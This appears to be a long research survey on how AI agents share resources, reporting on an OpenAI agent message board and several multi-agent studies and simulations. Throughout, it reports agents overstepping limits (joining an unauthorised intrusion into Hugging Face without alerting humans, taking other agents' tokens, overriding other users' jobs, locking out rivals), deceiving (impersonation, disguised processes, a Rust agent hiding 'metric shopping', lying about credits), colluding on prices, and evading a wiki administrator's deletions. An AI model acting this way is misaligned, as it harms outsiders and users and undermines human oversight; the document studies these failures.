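One team allowed only one member to write to a certain shared file, so that two agents couldn't overwrite each other's changes. The rule left the team stuck when the file disappeared and its writer, agent B, did not respond. A teammate, D, had a copy but wondered whether breaking the single-writer rule was worse than leaving the file missing. D recalled that another agent had once waited and then made an emergency replacement. It did the same, announcing a countdown and restoring the file when nobody vetoed. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over and said it would hold off on its own writes.

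Agents needed to know who had issued a hold or veto, but any agent could post under any name. At about 07:00 UTC on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. The agents responded with digital signatures. An agent signs a message with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching key that the agent has published.

An agent posted the first public key at 07:33, and by 09:51, 19 agents had posted one. They signed 429 messages that day, 90 of them with the first key. A signature could prove that the same agent had written two messages, but not that it was the first to use the name. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

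### The board and the repository as commons

Reading a message didn't use it up, which made the board's contents a public good. Room in the main list was more like a common-pool resource, because every new entry made the list longer for everyone. Agents split large files into hundreds or thousands of pieces, each a separate entry. The pieces the investigators could identify made up 87% of all entries from 7 to 13 July. By the evening of 9 July, the main list had reached 14 megabytes, or roughly 3.5 million tokens at four characters per token. The sender of a file bore only a small part of the burden of a longer list. Mailboxes eased the crowding for both senders and readers, because messages inside them did not lengthen the main list.

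On 4 July, before the main board existed, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run used the repository so heavily that it became unavailable. OpenAI took it offline the next day, and its agents lost both the service and their first message board. This was overuse but not necessarily defection, because the accounts of the outage don't include how the load was divided or whether any agent knew how much the repository could handle.

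Holds did not always protect a shared resource either. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent was blocking a queue others needed by sending automatic updates every few minutes, and that it had ignored requests to pause. Another agent found that someone had changed a shared set of files despite its HOLD, so a job was about to run the wrong code. But one agent kept to a hold even after noting that many others were violating it and had probably overwhelmed the queue. Bicchieri's account of human norms suggests that this agent would have stopped complying too.

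Vetoes work badly when silence counts as consent and the deadline is short. In one case, an agent posted a high-stakes proposal, allowed only about 40 seconds for objections, received none and went ahead. Suppose each agent checks the board once every ten minutes, at a random moment. Each agent then has a 1 in 15 chance of looking within the 40 seconds. Even if ten agents would object, the chance that none of them sees the proposal in time is (14/15)¹⁰, or about 50%. D's countdown was better justified because it followed a precedent the team had already accepted.

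Agents could also waver on their promises. An agent called KAM1196A had agreed to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task, but then tried to delay it for two hours. Another agent urged KAM1196A to keep its promise, arguing that KAM1196A had already lost its chance of passing and that the result could "save hundreds". KAM1196A was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, but reasoned that fairness required it to go ahead. It appears to have run the experiment, although the investigators are not certain.

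### Free-riding and sacrifice

Wijk and colleagues report that most agents shared their findings freely, though agents generally preferred work that would help them and a few concentrated on their own tasks. The researchers did not notice agents free-riding by working only on their own tasks while encouraging others to do the work that benefited everyone. Explicit trades, in which one agent offered help in return for the same help, were rare.

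Agents had less reason to free-ride here than in a fishery, because an agent that shares a finding still has it. That can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI's o3 withheld information in Yadav and colleagues' experiment even though it would have lost nothing by sharing. The agents on the board also had a common interest. Most believed the test would reject an answer found in an unintended way, and a general method for avoiding this would have helped them all.

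Some agents went further and risked their own tasks. On 9 July, one agent urged another to attempt a reset that might permanently crash its machine. The second agent announced the test and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, the others concluded that the crash was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

The less a volunteer gives up, the less altruism such an act requires. Suppose passing the test is worth 1 point to each agent, and an experiment ends the volunteer's run but raises the chances of 100 other agents by one percentage point each. The others gain 1 point in total, on average. A volunteer with a 50% chance of passing gives up half a point on average, so it should agree only if it values the others' points more than half as much as its own. If its chance is 2%, the threshold falls to one fiftieth.

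Many of the volunteers were in the second position, because they were nearly out of budget or believed they had disqualified themselves by seeing an answer they were not supposed to use. One agent with a large budget objected that it would forfeit its chance, but agreed under pressure after reasoning that its prospects were probably near zero anyway. But the agent that had first proposed one kind of risky experiment cancelled its own version minutes before finishing, because the risk to its task seemed too great. Self-interest explains much of this pattern, although agents also wrote that they were acting altruistically or ought to obey the collective.

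The agents made these sacrifices because they wrongly believed that the test checked how they had found their answers, and nobody on the board could correct them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so their elaborate division of labour to get around it did not improve their scores.

The investigators may also have missed free-riding. Their main set of transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the board, and these agents may have been unusually inclined to cooperate. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were at most 6% of them. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts systematically for agents helping their peers, but they list no such search for free-riding.

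The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators warn that the AI analysis may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was.

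### Five agents and a token pool

The agents on the board mostly shared information, which does not run out. In *The agents, they just want to talk* (September 2026), the blogger snats tried a small version in which agents shared a limited supply of output tokens. Five GPT-5.6 agents were told to live as long as possible, and each had its own token allowance. They could take more from the common pool and read and write files in a shared folder. Writing a message used up tokens, so talking shortened an agent's life.

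In one run, each agent started with 5,000 tokens and the pool with 2,000. The pool gained 1,000 tokens after a minute and another 1,000 every five minutes after that. The first agents to notice the pool raced to claim its tokens, but later the group left notes for one another and began to collaborate. The refills did not depend on how much anyone had taken, so the race affected only who got the tokens.

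In another run, each agent started with 2,000 tokens and had to sign its messages in a single public file. The agents again rushed to empty the pool. They then discovered that the tool for drawing tokens also worked on other agents, which snats had not intended or told them about. Agent-1 took 1,750 tokens from agent-3. The agents also kept using the public file to discuss how they could work together to take other agents' tokens.

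This evidence is anecdotal. The two runs differed in budget size, agent names and how the agents communicated, so comparing them can't show what led to the theft. An instruction to survive as long as possible also gives an agent an obvious reason to take tokens. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models on the July board, where agents gave their findings away. The same model can evidently share or take, depending on its instructions and on whether it loses what it gives away.

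### Why did the agents cooperate?

OpenAI thinks the habit came partly from training. It teaches its models to delegate work to other agents through an official tool. When it reviewed its training records, it found rare cases in which agents without the tool improvised their own channel. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as passing on data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Often one agent left a note for itself, and another found the note and realised that other agents were there.

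In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson adds that it matters how readily agents trained as subordinates will abandon their own task for one set by a group. That concern fits the volunteers who thought they should obey the collective. A firmer test would compare the same model trained with and without the collaboration tool.

Agents had a reason to look for help when a task was impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Time may explain part of this difference, because agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to find the board, and an agent can keep working on an impossible task until its budget runs out.

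The agents' similarity probably helped as well. They often understood messages that seem far too short for an outsider to follow, and agents with the same task could use each other's notes directly. But similarity alone does not produce a division of labour. Ezaki and colleagues' identical agents all crowded onto one server and left the other idle. On the July board, differences in task, budget and starting time may have given copies of one model reasons to do different things.

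A controlled experiment suggests that agents can start using one another's work without trying to cooperate. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared place to store notes, without telling them it was shared. Two of the agents each had half of a calculation, so neither could finish alone. The experiment was built independently twice, and both agents got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other. When each agent had a private store, no pair succeeded.

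The instructions included an ordinary reminder to check the workspace again before submitting. With GPT-6 Astra, agents read one another's entries in all 50 runs with the reminder and in only one run without it. Both versions of the experiment gave this result. Models also differed in whether they wrote down intermediate results. Abrahamsson and colleagues measured whether agents used another agent's entry, not whether they meant to communicate, so the experiment better explains how the agents could have met than why they made sacrifices.

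*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) compares the agents with people in disasters, who improvise new channels and norms when the usual ones fail. The resemblance may come from the situation or from human writing in the models' training data. Barrie and Törnberg raised the same difficulty about conventions in the naming game.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

Dawes's definition of a social dilemma includes only the players' payoffs, so a group can solve its own dilemma at someone else's expense. Suppose the five agents in the fishery stop fishing their own lake for a month and take 50 tons from a neighbour's lake instead. Each gets its usual 10 tons, and their own stock remains full. GovSim's measures would show perfect equality and no overuse because they would leave out the neighbour.

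When the intrusion into Hugging Face began, 533 agents were already established on the board, and over 90% of them joined in. Holds and vetoes helped the agents avoid getting in one another's way, but didn't protect Hugging Face, which had no vote. These norms could even weaken an agent's reluctance to act without authorisation. OpenAI describes one agent that had paused because it thought a step was unauthorised. When another agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline, the first treated the post as permission and carried on. A different agent acknowledged that the intrusion was outside its task, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

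Other agents refused to take part, and the veto on emailing a stranger protected at least one outsider from unwanted contact. But when Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts, they found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. Some took their concerns to the board instead, which meant asking the other participants for permission. Anderson argues that it is therefore difficult for developers to build agents that work well together but do not collude.

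Sometimes the shared resource belongs to someone outside the group of agents. According to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on public wikis in mid-2026, mostly on a 25-year-old German-language wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. The agents were working on timed research questions, and many faced questions that others had already answered, so they pooled their results. When an administrator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup with a name that would put it near the end of that order.

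In *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, Lütje (2026) reconstructed the episode from the wiki's public records and found that the agents had settled on common formats within a day. Across 510 groups of agents whose progress was visible in those records, the groups that coordinated more did not reliably get further. The records don't show whether the agents' answers were correct, so coordination may have helped in ways that Lütje could not measure. The wiki's administrator had to clean up thousands of pages.

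## What happens when agents that share a resource serve different users?

The agents on the July message board all worked for one company, and an agent that held back in GovSim gave up only points in a game. But when an agent acting for a person takes 10 tons instead of 20, its user bears the loss and may never have agreed to it. An agent's loyalty to its user can therefore conflict with the group's interest. When users' requests are incompatible, no agent has the authority to decide whose takes priority.

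Such a conflict need not be a social dilemma. Suppose two users' agents share 100 units of computing budget tonight, and each has a job that needs 60. If both start, each job gets 50 units and neither finishes. If only one starts, its job finishes and the other user gets nothing. Dawes's definition compares payoffs only within a single party, so it can't be used to decide which job should run. Someone has to compare how much each job is worth to its user, and each agent has a reason to describe its own user's job as urgent. The agents could take turns over two nights, but only if the deadline of the user who goes second allows it.

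### Shared budgets with and without a coordinator

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) measured what a group loses when each user has a separate agent. They compared teams of these agents with a coordinator, a single agent that receives every user's request. Some teams could exchange messages, while silent teams could not. The 77 scenarios cover four simulated settings: a shared budget of API tokens (25 scenarios), a queue for merging code (3), a clinic's calendar (24) and group orders or bookings made by personal assistants (25). They tested Qwen3.8-max, two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol and Terra), though not every model ran in every setting. They ran most scenarios 20 times per arrangement.

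In the token-budget setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each leave an agent a list of jobs to run overnight. In one scenario, four users have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. The users indicate a job's importance only by mentioning deadlines and consequences. Paliskara and colleagues used these details to assign each job a value, then scored groups by the value of the work they finished, as a share of the best possible total. Opus 5 reached 64% as a coordinator, 30% in teams that could talk and 7% in silent teams. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

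Equal shares work well in GovSim but can leave the group with nothing here. Some jobs have two stages worth 12 points each, and an unfinished stage earns no points. Suppose the budget covers three such stages and four agents split it equally. Each agent completes three quarters of its first stage, so the group earns nothing, whereas finishing three stages would have earned 36 points. In the experiment, larger teams scored lower, and spending on unfinished work was the factor most strongly associated with their low scores.

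Many agents in the larger teams never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, so the larger teams had fewer active agents on average (1.6 instead of 2.6). With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams also faced different scenarios, so their size may not explain the whole drop.

Some agents overstepped by stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent, which the tools allowed. Agents running on the GPT and Qwen models did this 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5's agents did it 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5's never did. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them. A takeover can thus raise the group's total value, and any score based on it, while overriding a user who had no say.

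In the merge-queue setting, four users each want a code change repaired and added to a shared project before a release, but there are too few testing machines for all four. Opus 5's teams achieved 81% of the best possible value and Sonnet 5's 78%, compared with 92% and 93% for their coordinators. Among pairs of merged changes, the teams merged the more valuable one first only 19% to 49% of the time, compared with about half the time for a random order.

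Adding a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, helped Claude teams of every size in the token-budget setting, whether the lead controlled all the jobs or could only give advice. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not. In the merge queue, Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's priorities did about as well without a lead as with one. The teams thus seem to have needed an agreed ranking more than a leader. But the researchers or the release manager supplied that ranking, and users who disagree about whose work matters most would first have to agree on one.

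### The clinic and the group order

In the clinic, patients with urgent problems call on a morning when the calendar is already full. To succeed, an agent must book the urgent patient before a deadline and find a new time for the routine patient who loses a slot. Each caller has an agent, so teams have 17 to 52 members. The facts that make a case urgent are all in one call in half the scenarios and spread over two to five calls in the rest. The table gives success rates for coordinators and for teams that could talk.

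| Model | One call: coordinator | One call: team | Scattered: coordinator | Scattered: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

Scattering the facts widened GPT-5.6 Sol's gap from 4 points to 36, which suggests that its agents failed to pool what they knew. Opus 5's gap hardly changed. In 57% of the scattered cases that Opus 5's teams missed, the agent that acted last had all the facts. Its agents often booked the patient on a later day rather than displace someone today. Messages lowered Opus 5's success rate from 81.0% to 69.5% on the same runs. Even without messages, agents could read one another's notes in the patients' records.

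Better instructions prevented most of these failures. Paliskara and colleagues told each agent to give urgent patients a same-day visit, to use facts from other callers and to book before ending the call. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5's teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5's. Both improved rates exceed the coordinators' scores, but only the teams got the new instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that separate agents are better. The improvement suggests that much of the original gap came from poor judgement about bookings rather than divided loyalty.

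The personal assistants fill a shared food cart under a spending cap, or book lodging where the travellers' payments must add up to the price. In each scenario, one user makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. Nine scenarios involve safety, such as a user who must eat early because of medication. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams did.

The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often too late. Someone sent it to that agent in 94% to 99% of completed team runs, but the agent had it in its context (the text a model works from) when it ordered in only 47% to 67%. Agents that had seen the request honoured it 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% for agents that had not, so late delivery explains much but not all of the failure.

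In 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent also overrode another by making an edit that went against the request, such as removing the item its owner wanted. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, an agent made a claim about a person that its information did not support. Claude Opus 5 identified these claims, and the researchers did not check its labels against human judgement. They also did not establish that overrides or unsupported claims caused the poor results.

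To test fixes, Paliskara and colleagues reran team runs that had failed. With no fix, Opus 5 honoured the request in 45.5% of reruns, which shows how much the results vary by chance. Letting only a lead place the order raised this to 47.4%, and a software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages raised it to 73.1%. For Sonnet 5, the three figures were 30.3%, 29.4% and 62.3%. Restricting orders to a lead presumably made little difference because a lead can also place an order before reading its messages.

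The researchers plan to release 74 of the scenarios, all except the merge queue, as a benchmark called MAMUBench. Running all 74 once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, which makes the experiments too expensive for most other groups to repeat.

### Diffusion of responsibility

When only one or two agents in a team of sixteen do anything, the team resembles a crowd of bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for it in teams of Claude agents that share one goal, where a conflict between users can't explain the inaction.

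In the main task, agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Of 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so catching 27 of them costs at least 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The agents can't meet both targets, so they have to choose between safety and cost.

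Srinivasan and colleagues gave this task either to a single agent or to a team of one manager agent and eight programmer agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On another task, a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's general capability is therefore not enough to predict how safely a team of its copies will behave.

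Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice that it harmed patients and try to fix it. Across all models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. When the researchers controlled for those three behaviours, the difference shrank to 3.9 points. The Claude model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have made the link between behaviours and scores look stronger, but it had to support each label with a quotation from the transcript. In the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

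Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one programmer the safety lead, with the power to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. A company can appoint such a lead within its own team, but agents that work for four unrelated people can have one only if their users or the operator of the shared resource grant one of them that authority.

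### Three agents and one codebase

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model incompatible instructions to rewrite one program, each in a different language. The program was on a fourth machine, which the agents accessed from their own separate machines. At first, the agents did not know about one another. The researchers tested each model in 120 four-hour runs.

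On every model, agents soon assumed that the other two were obstructing them on purpose, though neither had meant any harm when it began its rewrite. They sabotaged one another's work, shut down rival processes and disguised their own. This is more direct evidence for Reid and colleagues' concern that agents will mistake a failure of coordination for hostility.

Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all agreed on a resolution. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

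Agents that end in a truce may have behaved badly earlier. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out before reversing the lockout and making peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and can resort to force sooner.

Agents can avoid clashes by working on separate files. In another test, Anthropic had swarms of agents build a computer game. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents changed the same files and often had to abandon conflicting work. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but largely because each kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still merged most of their changes. Working on separate files did not help the three agents that had to replace the same program.

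In several Mythos 5 runs, those agents settled the matter with a tournament that compared how well the program performed in each language. The agent assigned to Rust looked for a test that the others would accept as neutral but that Rust would probably win. In its written reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The agents assigned to Go and TypeScript lost, conceded gracefully and abandoned their users' instructions.

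### Does a truce serve the users?

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary, appeared three days after Anthropic published its results. The three users' instructions were incompatible, so at most one user could get what they had asked for. A truce can still be the best outcome for all three if the agents stop, undo the damage and ask a person to decide, as they did in many of Anthropic's successful runs. The users then lose some time but keep control of the decision.

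The Go and TypeScript agents settled their dispute with a tournament without asking their users, which took the decision away from the users. The user who wanted TypeScript may have chosen it because colleagues could maintain the code, and a speed test doesn't measure that. Lawyers face a similar problem when they negotiate, which is why they normally need a client's consent to settle.

If nobody is available to ask, a tournament has some merit. If each agent were equally likely to win, each user would have a one in three chance of a finished rewrite, which is better than a fight that leaves no working program. But this argument depends on a fair test. When one agent picks the measure so that its own language wins, the other two users have little reason to accept the result. The Rust agent's loyalty to its user hurt the other two users, whose own agents sacrificed their interests to keep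 the peace.

Anthropic's 98% figure measures how often agents stopped fighting, but not how often their users were well served. A better measure would also record whether each agent told its user about the conflict and whether the user would have accepted the settlement.

### Flooded queues and runaway loops

Agents also crowd one another out when they have no dispute. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Each agent improved its own chances by adding to everyone's load, as clients do when they send the retries that Amazon's engineers call selfish.

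Anthropic attributes such failures partly to conformity among copies of one model. In an early version of the game-building test, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate code branches the same name. A shared forum might help agents agree on a protocol, but Anthropic expects this to depend on their instructions and on how readily the model collaborates.

An agent can also waste resources because it obeys the wrong person. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents with email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual machines. Each agent had an owner, but other people could send it messages. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents fail. According to the project's website (Bau Lab, 2026), someone who was not their owner told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages. The agents did so for about an hour before they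 cancelled the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going.

The person who starts such a loop does not pay for it, so an agent that obeys strangers in effect turns its owner's private budget into a common-pool resource. The researchers were looking for failures, so their cases show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

### Price collusion

When agents that serve different users do cooperate, they may harm outsiders. Anthropic had three to eight agents act as competing sellers, each told to maximise its own profit and paying the same wholesale price of 10. In this pricing game, called Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller.

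Suppose four sellers each have a unit cost of 10, charge 15, and share 100 customers equally. Each sells 25 units and makes a profit of 125. A seller that cuts its price to 14 wins all 100 customers and makes 400, so every seller is tempted to undercut the rest until the price approaches 10. The sellers face a social dilemma, and their customers benefit from lower prices as long as the sellers fail to cooperate.

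When Anthropic's agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but fierce competition would also push identical sellers to the same price. A price that stayed well above 10 would be evidence of collusion, but Anthropic does not report the level. At least in the runs with a channel, each agent served its own principal well, while the customers, whom no agent represented, paid more.

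### Emergence World

The agents in Emergence World have no users, but each has a private reason to take from the others because it must keep itself alive. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes this simulated town, which the company Emergence AI built. Ten agents live there for 15 days. Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. It recharges by spending credits. It starts with three credits and can earn more by persuading other agents to vote it a grant. It can also ask for gifts or steal, although the rules prohibit theft, violence, arson and deception.

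Emergence AI ran five worlds that differed only in the models behind the agents. The crime counts below cover assaults, thefts and arson, and come from the company's own post, *Emergence World*. The last column counts confirmed lies, mostly cases in which an agent begged for credits and said it had none when records showed it had some.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed lies |
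|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Mixed models | 3 | 352 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |

No agents died in the Gemini world, which had by far the most crime. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly broke a rule, but they all died within seven days because they failed to do what survival required. Theft made up only 71 of the 183 crimes in the Grok world. The rest were 106 assaults and 6 cases of arson, according to Avaz's *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu*, a Bosnian news report. The Claude agents committed no crimes but told the most confirmed lies, perhaps partly because all ten lived for the full 15 days and had more time to tell them.

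The instructions encouraged some of this behaviour. They told agents that punching or intimidating others would restore "influence", one of the needs agents had to maintain, but warned in the same passage that violence was criminal. They also listed stealing as a way to get credits, while calling it illegal and risky. The crime counts therefore partly reflect how each model handled contradictory instructions.

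Emergence AI also argues that safe agents can pick up bad habits from others, because Claude agents committed no crimes in their own world but did in the mixed one. This is very little evidence, since the two Claude agents in the mixed world committed three crimes in 8,168 actions. Grok agents changed far more, and for the better, as crimes fell from 4.6% of their actions in their own world to 0.4% in the mixed one. The totals are also uncertain, since Akkil and colleagues' breakdown of the mixed world adds up to 237 crimes rather than 352.

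All these figures come from one representative run per world. Akkil and colleagues say repeated runs had similar overall outcomes, but they make no statistical claims and used each developer's cheaper models. Emergence AI also presents the results as a reason to adopt formally verified safety systems, so it has a commercial interest in striking findings. The simulation is best read as a demonstration of what can happen, not as a ranking of models.

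In September 2026 the company released a second version with seven worlds, a 16-day trial and staged shocks such as phishing attacks. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that agents in one scenario accepted false information from others without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. According to the Bulgarian news report *Нова притеснителна симулация*, the town with only Grok agents ended on the fourth day, when the agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate. The first Grok town had lasted about as long.

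## Which rules stop agents from exhausting a shared resource?

A rule can protect a shared resource by making restraint worthwhile or by making overuse impossible. The communities Ostrom studied mostly made restraint worthwhile, while network engineers usually try to make overuse impossible. Researchers have tried several human institutions on AI agents, including fines, reputations, elections and laws.

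### Ostrom's design principles

Ostrom compared commons that had lasted for generations with others that had failed, and in 1990 she set out eight features that the lasting ones tended to have. Her later paper, *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, reviews what researchers had learned about these features. The table applies them to an invented case in which four companies' agents share a quota of 100 requests a minute.

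| Principle | In a shared request quota |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users and the resource | The four companies are the users, however many agents each one runs. The resource is 100 requests a minute. |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with benefits in proportion to contributions | A company that pays 40% of the bill gets a guaranteed 40% of the quota. If long requests cause the congestion, the limit counts tokens instead of requests. |
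| A say for users in changing the rules | Each company has a vote on how to divide the quota. |
| Monitoring by users, or by people who answer to them | Every company sees a live count of what each of the others is using. |
| Sanctions that start small and grow | The first breach brings a warning and a one-minute slowdown. A second halves the company's share for a day, and persistent abuse leads to suspension. |
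| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A person whom all four companies accept decides within an hour whether a burst was an emergency, a bug or abuse. |
| Outside authorities that respect the users' right to organise | The service provider accepts the companies' own division of the quota. |
| Nested layers of rules in large systems | The provider limits the group, the group limits each company, and each company limits its agents. |

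A limit on use has to apply to each company rather than each agent, because a company can start a hundred new agents in a minute. Monitoring agents is easier than monitoring fishing boats at sea, since the provider's software already logs every request. But the log can't show whether a request was worth making, or whether two accounts secretly belong to the same company. The first penalty should be mild, such as a warning, because heavy use is often caused by accident, for example by a faulty retry loop. The warning also has to reach whoever can fix the fault, which may be a person rather than the agent.

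### Communication and punishment in the laboratory

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested whether people can keep an agreement without an outside enforcer. The title alludes to Thomas Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are only words. Groups of eight played the token game described earlier. In some versions they could talk, and in some they could pay a fee to fine another participant. The table gives the net return from the shared resource as a share of the maximum.

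| Condition | Return | Return after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated discussion | 73% | 73% |
| Fines without discussion | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, with fines that the experimenters introduced | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, with fines that the group chose to have | 93% | 90% |

Participants would have earned 39% if they had behaved as game theory predicts. Fines without discussion reduced overuse, but participants spent most of the gain on punishing one another. A single conversation made fines far more useful, presumably because they then knew what they had agreed to and fined only those who broke the agreement.

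The 90% figure suggests that people use a punishment system better when they have chosen it. But only a few groups made that choice, and they may have been more cooperative from the start. Groups that discussed fines and decided against them earned 56%.

### Sanctions on AI agents

Dante, in *Behavior in Silico*, rebuilt the experiment with language-model agents and reproduced its central results. This is weaker evidence than a new finding would be, because the models' training data may have included descriptions of such a well-known experiment. Dante also varied the models, prompts, bargaining rules and property rights, which better tests whether the agents are doing more than repeating those descriptions.

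*Restitution Over Deterrence* tests a rule that lets agents in a simulated fishery vote to return an offender's catch to the lake immediately. Without this rule, a single greedy outsider emptied the lake within two or three rounds, and social pressure from the other agents generally failed to prevent it. The rule improved results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models. Expelling the outsider or returning the catch later worked less well.

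Regrowth is a likely explanation. Suppose an outsider takes 50 of the 100 tons in a lake like GovSim's and four other agents take 10 each, which leaves 10 tons. If the group returns the 50 tons at once, the lake holds 60 tons, which grow back to 100. If it returns them after the fish have regrown, the lake holds only 70. If it expels the outsider without recovering the catch, the lake holds 20 after regrowth, and the others must stop fishing for three months before it is full again.

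If an agent exceeds its request quota, the system can deduct the excess from its next allowance. This is the nearest equivalent to returning the requests, which is impossible once a server has processed them. The deduction deters overuse but doesn't help another agent whose request failed in the meantime.

Two of the models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone. An enforced vote also works on an outsider that doesn't respond to persuasion.

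### Reputation

Reputation requires only that agents remember one another's behaviour and can act on it, whereas a fine requires someone with the power to collect it. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a reputation system called RepuNet in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. After each encounter, an agent describes its partner's conduct and scores it from −1 to 1. It can share its opinion with other agents, and it decides whether to stay connected to the partner.

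Twenty GPT-4o mini agents, some selfish and some prosocial, used the system in three settings. They played a Prisoner's Dilemma, chose whether to join an energy-saving programme, or invested money with partners who promised to share the proceeds. The table gives average cooperation over the last five rounds of five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
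| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Cooperative agents formed clusters and cut off those with bad reputations. Gossip added little, and about 90% of it was positive. Part of the reputation system's effect may come from the prompts, because agents with the system were prompted to judge reputation partly by willingness to help and cooperate, and to assess themselves. Agents without the system never received this reminder of what counts as good behaviour.

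Reputation may also be less effective at protecting a shared quota, because agents can't refuse to deal with a heavy user. Unless the operator limits its access, the heavy user still uses up requests that others could have made. None of the three settings has a stock that agents can exhaust.

### Contracts, mediators and repeated play

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared reputation with other mechanisms in the same games. They tested six model configurations in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and a pricing game called the Traveler's Dilemma. They told each model to maximise its own points and had it play with every possible combination of the others.

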